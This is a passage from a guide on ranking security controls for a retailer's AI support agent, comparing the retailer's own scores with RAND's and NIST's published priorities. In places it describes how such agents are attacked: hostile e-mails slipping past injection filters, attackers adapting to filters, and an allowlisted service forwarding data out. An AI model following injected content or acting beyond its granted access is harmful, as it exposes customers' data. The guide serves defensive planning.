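The retailer should keep cost out of the scores. If cheapness were a sixth criterion, system-prompt hardening might get 3 points for taking half a day, which would raise its total to 5. An expensive inventory would get none and stay at 4. The hardening would then move into the medium tier and rank above the inventory, although it would protect no more than before. The Government Analysis Function's guide likewise keeps costs out of the criteria and weights, and compares costs with benefits afterwards. The Australian scheme also rates cost and user resistance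 separately from effectiveness.

Dividing each total by its cost gives odd results. If per-customer access took 15 days of work, it would get 0.8 points per day, while system-prompt hardening, the weakest control on the list, would get 4 and come first. The guide recommends ranking by benefit per unit of cost when a team can choose several options within a budget, but only if the benefit is on a scale where zero means no value and 10 is worth twice as much as 5. The retailer's totals aren't on such a scale, but estimates of benefit in dollars are, so the team can divide those by cost where it has them.

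The role cost should play depends on the tier. For critical controls, cost can affect which control the retailer uses, but not whether the retailer needs one. If per-customer access is too expensive, the retailer can look for another way to bring the risk within its limit, or give up the function. If neither is acceptable, the agent probably isn't worth running.

If the agent stays off until every critical control is in place, the order of work within the critical tier makes no difference to safety. Order matters in the high tier because the agent is running while those controls are built. Suppose one engineer needs three days for refund approval and five for logging. Starting with refund approval leaves that gap open for 3 days and the logging gap for 8, a total of 11 days. Starting with logging leaves the logging gap open for 5 days and the refund gap for 8, a total of 13. If the two gaps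 are about equally serious, the shorter job should come first.

A low-tier control that takes very little money or effort can also go ahead early. For example, the retailer can reword the agent's instructions this afternoon, as long as this doesn't delay critical work and nobody treats it as a reason to skip a better control.

### When to rank again

A ranking describes the system at the time of scoring. CERT/CC notes that some facts behind a security decision are fairly stable, such as how much a system contributes to an organisation's mission, while others can change quickly, such as whether somebody has published an attack. The retailer should decide in advance which events require it to review which scores, but it doesn't need to redo the whole table every week.

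| Event | Example | What to score again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | Risk, jewels, paths and blast radius |
| New data | The agent can now read payment details | Risk, jewels and blast radius |
| Incident | A plug-in that the retailer also uses leaks another company's data | Risk and paths |
| Failed control | A test shows that an approved address forwards data elsewhere | That control, and any that relied on it |

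A new tool may also need a control that wasn't on the list. Refund approval doesn't cover changes to a delivery address, so the retailer might require the agent to confirm each change with the customer through a separate channel. That control needs its own scores. If its scores put it in the critical tier, the tool should stay off until the control is ready.

The retailer has to make these reviews part of its change process, because the agent won't prompt them. Help Net Security points out that a person with access to financial records can be questioned and stopped, whereas an agent runs continuously without a natural pause for review. It also warns that approving an AI tool only confirms that staff may use it. Approval doesn't show that the tool's access will still be appropriate after the system around it changes.

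When a control doesn't work, the right response depends on whether the retailer can repair it. If the allowlist includes a service that forwards data, the retailer can remove that service. The allowlist stays in the critical tier, but the team should treat it as missing and switch off the functions that depend on it until that service is removed. If attackers who adapt to the filter get past it most of the time, the retailer may not be able to repair it. The filter's score for critical risk should then drop from 2 to 1, which lowers its total to 3 and makes it a defence improvement. Any control that lost credit because the filter covered the same attack should get that credit back.

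The retailer will only learn about such failures if it looks for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends hands-on testing to check that security measures work as installed. To test the allowlist, the retailer could simply ask the agent to send a harmless file to an address that isn't on the list.

An incident can be one that happened to another organisation, and a near miss can be just as informative. If a hostile e-mail gets past the filter and only the access limit stops it, no data leaks, but the retailer learns that the filter is weaker and its agent a more attractive target than it assumed.

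Shostack + Friends warn that teams that set priorities without saying so may never return to the threats they ignored. The retailer should therefore keep the low-tier controls on the list, with the date each was last scored and the event that would change its score. For system-prompt hardening, that event might be a test in which a new wording stops most attacks even after attackers adapt to it.

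## How published AI security guidance ranks controls

The retailer could skip the scoring and adopt a ranking that experts have published. Several exist for AI systems, but their criteria differ and aren't always explained, so the same control can come first in one ranking and outside the top five in another without either being wrong.

### RAND's weighted threats

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, rank controls for AI systems of every type. The guide divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, and lists the controls for each phase in order of how much risk they could reduce. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the order comes from a weighted sum of threats that OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group, have catalogued. The natural reading is:

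*score of a control = sum of the weights of all the threats it mitigates*

RAND's explanation doesn't give the weights. The accompanying *Risk Assessment and Security Control Prioritization Tool* bases its advice on the user's answers, so it may rank controls in a different order from the guide.

In the design phase, RAND has a separate list for each thing that needs protection:

| What needs protection | First control on the list |
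|---|---|
| Algorithms | Penetration tests and simulated break-ins |
| Staff | Access to sensitive data according to security clearance |
| The organisation's own computers | A firewall that scans requests and responses |
| Cloud computers | Confidential computing, which processes data in secure enclaves |
| Data | Continuous monitoring for unauthorised access |

The retailer is more interested in the operation phase. RAND gives one list for AI that employees use and another for AI in customer-facing products. The number in brackets is how many threats each control mitigates, counted from the full lists in the appendix "RAND's *Operate*".

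| Place | Internal use | Customer-facing products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring of interactions with the model (19) | Strict input validation (11) |
| 2 | Strict input validation (11) | Monitoring of interactions with the model (9) |
| 3 | Firewalls, gateways and network segmentation (8) | Firewalls, gateways and network segmentation (8) |
| 4 | Encryption of data in transit (8) | Protection of keys and credentials (6) |
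| 5 | Regular security assessments (6) | Review of changes to data, code and configuration (6) |

In both lists, a plain count of threats puts these five controls in the same order. The weights may have settled the ties, but they don't otherwise change that order. The retailer can therefore learn a lot about the ranking from how RAND assigned threats to controls.

Some of those assignments are hard to explain. The monitoring control is worded identically in both lists, but RAND assigns it ten more threats in the list for internal use. One of them is excessive agency, OWASP's term for an AI system with more power or freedom to act than it should have. Monitoring an agent's behaviour seems just as useful against this threat when customers use the agent. If monitoring had the same 19 threats in both lists, it would rank first in both by number of threats.

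The count also depends on how many names a threat has. OWASP's list for language models includes "model theft", its list for machine learning includes "model stealing", and BIML's includes "model extraction". A software interface that prevents anyone from copying the model's weights gets credit for all three, though they are largely the same threat. Excessive agency appears in only one list. The ranking's weights could correct for such overlaps, but readers can't check whether they do. The names of the language-model threats come from the 2023 edition of OWASP's list, which OWASP has since revised.

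The next table compares RAND's counts for customer-facing products with the tiers the retailer reached by adding its own scores. The controls don't match exactly; for example, input validation covers more than an injection filter.

| RAND's control | Threats | Closest control for the support agent | Retailer's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict input validation | 11 | Input filter | Medium |
| Monitoring of interactions | 9 | Logging of tool calls | High |
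| Firewalls, gateways and segmentation | 8 | Outbound allowlist | Critical |
| Separate tokens and minimum privileges | 5 | Per-customer access and short-lived tokens | Critical |
| Inventory of models | 4 | Inventory | Medium, but critical for the agent's own entry |
| Fixed role and instructions for the model | 3 | System-prompt hardening | Defence improvement |

The biggest disagreement is over minimum privileges. They are among the retailer's most urgent controls, but at least six of RAND's controls address more threats. Weighting the threats differently would not easily change this. If every other threat had a weight of 1, excessive agency would need a weight above 7 for minimum privileges to overtake input validation.

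A threat count comes closest to measuring critical risk, especially if the weights reflect likelihood and harm, but it doesn't account for how much of each threat a control removes. Suppose a filter removes 30% of each of its 11 threats, and minimum privileges remove 80% of each of their five. Multiplying the number of threats by the share removed gives the filter 3.3 points and minimum privileges 4.0, so minimum privileges now rank higher. These percentages are invented, but a team using RAND's method could make the same correction with its own estimates.

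The threat count largely leaves out the other four criteria. RAND groups some controls by asset but doesn't compare the value of the assets, so protecting customer records could count for no more than protecting a public returns policy. The count credits input validation with addressing prompt injection, even though the attack path stays open to anyone who gets past the filter. It doesn't separately measure how much damage a successful attack would do. The inventory is credited with addressing four threats, but not with supporting the controls that depend on it.

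RAND calls its order a starting point and notes that an organisation's risks depend on its threats and existing controls. It also describes the lifecycle lists as additions to a baseline that every system must have, and includes access control in all four phases. The retailer may therefore still need a control that RAND ranks low.

### NIST's dispute over priorities

NIST tried simple labels instead of a calculated order. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework consists of outcomes an organisation should achieve, and it leaves the choice of controls open. One outcome is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware.

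The draft gave each outcome a separate priority in three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) repeats the definitions:

| Priority | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, High | Among the most critical outcomes, which organisations should typically address immediately if they have the resources |
| 2, Moderate | Next, after the high-priority outcomes |
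| 3, Foundational | Generally important, but possibly less urgent |

Organisations could raise or lower these priorities to suit their own risks, resources and regulations. An outcome's priority could also differ between focus areas. Managing identities, for instance, was priority 1 for securing AI systems and for thwarting attacks, but priority 2 for using AI in defence.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Commenters who discussed its priority scheme found it unclear. They asked for different terms, sharper definitions and an extra level. They also wanted to know how NIST had set the priorities, and what it meant when one outcome had different priorities in different areas.

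NIST's label for the third priority, "foundational", was particularly confusing. NIST added that the label did not mean low priority. Most readers would probably expect a foundation to come first, and some organisations might consider the third-priority outcomes their most critical.

At an online meeting on 28 April 2026, NIST presented four options. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for that meeting, shows how each would treat the management of identities when securing AI systems:

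| Option | What would change | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep three levels and refine their definitions | 1 |
| 2 | Add a fourth level for activities that should come first, such as prerequisites | 4 |
| 3 | Show how much AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones | Minimal |
| 4 | Remove the priorities | None |

The second option comes closest to treating foundational controls as a separate criterion, and it would have fixed the placement of foundations third. But a single level for all prerequisites would bring some forward too early, which the retailer's inheritance rule avoids. The example also adds confusion, because the new first level is apparently number 4.

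The third option would have measured novelty instead of importance. Giving each AI system its own traceable identity is close to ordinary practice, which presumably explains the "minimal" label, but it was priority 1 in the draft. In the example for thwarting attacks, NIST says that standard cybersecurity practices apply, but it still gave the outcome priority 1 in the draft because AI makes it easier for attackers to gain access to credentials.

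NIST preferred the fourth option, mainly because the profile is for organisations of every sector and level of experience, and a hospital, a shop and a power company may need different priorities. It also expected any priorities to go out of date as AI changes. An organisation that uses several NIST profiles could find that they rank the same outcome differently, and two organisations in one sector might resolve the conflict in different ways.

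Several of NIST's other reasons for omitting priorities concern the document itself. Because the profile is about a technology, NIST wanted it to focus on what is specific to AI. It pointed out that its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services have no priorities either. In the focus area on defence, readers couldn't easily tell whether a priority reflected the problems or the opportunities of using AI. NIST also argued that the profile's explanations and references would still help organisations set their own priorities.

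NIST's most practical reason concerns budgets. A security team may use the profile to justify its spending. If NIST gives the lowest priority to an outcome the team considers critical, that label could make it harder to get funding for it.

The essay says much less in favour of keeping priorities, but it acknowledges that they can help organisations with limited resources decide what to address first. This matters most for small organisations. A bank can employ people to turn explanations into a ranking, whereas a retailer with one security engineer may start at the top of the document. Without the labels, readers still have to choose what to do first, and an inexperienced reader might choose worse than NIST.

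The budget argument also supports using priority labels, since a high-priority label from NIST can help a team get money. Priorities may go out of date, but so will the explanations, and NIST could date the labels and revise them. Conflicts with other profiles are harder to avoid, though NIST could have stated which profile takes precedence.

The essay's summary of the comments lists no requests to remove the priorities, though some commenters may have wanted that. Most of the requests it does list would improve the priorities, so the summary gives more support to repairing the scheme than to removing it. Participants in NIST's 2025 working sessions had already helped refine priorities for each focus area.

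NIST's decision seems defensible, because a single number can't serve a hospital and a shop equally well. A better compromise might be to rank controls for one use at a time. NIST's separate project to select SP 800-53 controls for AI already works this way. According to the slides, the project starts with a use case, assesses the risks, chooses controls and then looks for gaps, and NIST plans a volume on agents. But the method assumes the organisation already has a security programme and an explicit limit on the risk it will tolerate, which many small retailers don't have.

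NIST planned to publish the next draft of the profile in 2026 but doesn't seem to have done so yet. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, describes the profile as still in development. The new name follows the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence" and doesn't indicate what will happen to the priorities. NIST has said it prefers to remove them, but that may not be its final decision.

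### Why a general ranking needs adapting

A general ranking depends on assumptions about who will use it. RAND's lists include threats to developers, such as model theft, and threats to companies that only rent a model. The retailer can see how much this matters by deleting the threats it mostly has to leave to its vendor, which are model theft and tampering with the model or its training data.

| RAND's control for customer-facing products | All threats | Without the vendor's threats |
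|---|---|---|
| Protection of keys and credentials | 6 | 6 |
| Review of changes to data, code and configuration | 6 | 2 |
| Separate tokens and minimum privileges | 5 | 4 |
| Software interface that prevents copying of the weights | 3 | 0 |

The review of changes falls from joint fourth place to near the bottom, and the interface for the weights drops out of the ranking, though both might be essential for a developer. No set of general weights could rank the controls correctly for both companies.

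Besides deleting threats, the retailer has to split the review of changes into two controls, leave the part about training data to the vendor and score the rest itself. The rest covers configuration changes, including those to the support agent's tools and permissions. The two remaining threats are both about the supply chain and don't reflect the benefit of noticing when those tools and permissions change.

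A ranking also depends on who benefits from the spending, so even a perfect list of priorities for the whole field could be wrong for one company. Research into models that reliably distinguish instructions from data could be among the best investments for AI security as a whole, because one success would protect many thousands of agents. But the retailer would get only a tiny share of that benefit and can't wait for the result before launching its agent. It can install a refund ceiling this week, though that control is of no interest to researchers.

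General rankings remain useful for finding omissions. If a control is near the top of a published list but missing from the retailer's own, the team should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as that the control addresses a threat that only concerns developers. If nobody at the retailer had thought of the control, the team should score it against the five criteria like any other.

### Where the rankings put least privilege

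The retailer considers limits on the agent's access critical. Published schemes put least privilege, or controls closely related to it, in very different places:

| Scheme | Position | What determines the position |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels for model weights | Lowest level, which developers complete first | The attackers that the control stops |
| RAND's guide, access to model weights | First | Weighted threats |
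| RAND's guide, staff access to data | Fourth of five | Weighted threats |
| RAND's guide, customer-facing products | Not in the first five | Weighted threats |
| NIST's old priority codes | First group, with 121 other controls | Mainly which controls others depend on |
| NIST's SP 800-53 baselines | Only for moderate-impact and high-impact systems | The harm that a failure of the system could do |

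RAND's guide alone ranks least privilege in three different positions. For model weights, it puts restrictions by role and privilege first, which makes sense because few people need to read the weights, so a strict limit disrupts little work and blocks many ways to steal them. For staff, least privilege comes fourth, behind access based on security clearance. That gap is hard to justify, since both controls limit who can open sensitive data, and RAND's summary table lists only one extra threat that the clearance rule addresses, a supply chain attack.

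Narrow access ranks low for customer-facing products because the ranking counts the threats each control addresses. A filter addresses many kinds of attack, while narrow access mainly limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The retailer can't rely on a filter, so it should follow OWASP's 2026 edition here and favour limits on what the model may do.

NIST's baselines differ because they depend on the impact of the whole system. Leaving out least privilege is reasonable for a program that can only display opening hours, but the retailer should base its support desk's impact level on what the agent's account can do.

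All the schemes treat access as important, and none leaves it until last. The RAND list that omits minimum privileges from its first five controls still ranks protection of keys and credentials fourth. NIST's draft profile gave priority 1 to separate identities for AI systems.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guides share sources and contributors. RAND counts OWASP's threats, and NIST's slides cite the OWASP AI Exchange. The *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the training organisation SANS, also follow the AI Exchange. Contributors to the SANS guidelines include Ken Huang, who announced OWASP's scoring system for agents, and Sounil Yu, who co-wrote the AI Defense Matrix. An omission in OWASP's lists could easily recur in all of these documents.

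The schemes disagree more about inventories. CIS and NIST's old codes put an inventory of devices or system components in their first group. RAND lists an inventory of models in customer-facing products as addressing only four threats, and at least 11 other controls address more. This disagreement matters little for the support agent, because the retailer already knows about it, but matters much more for any agent that nobody has listed.
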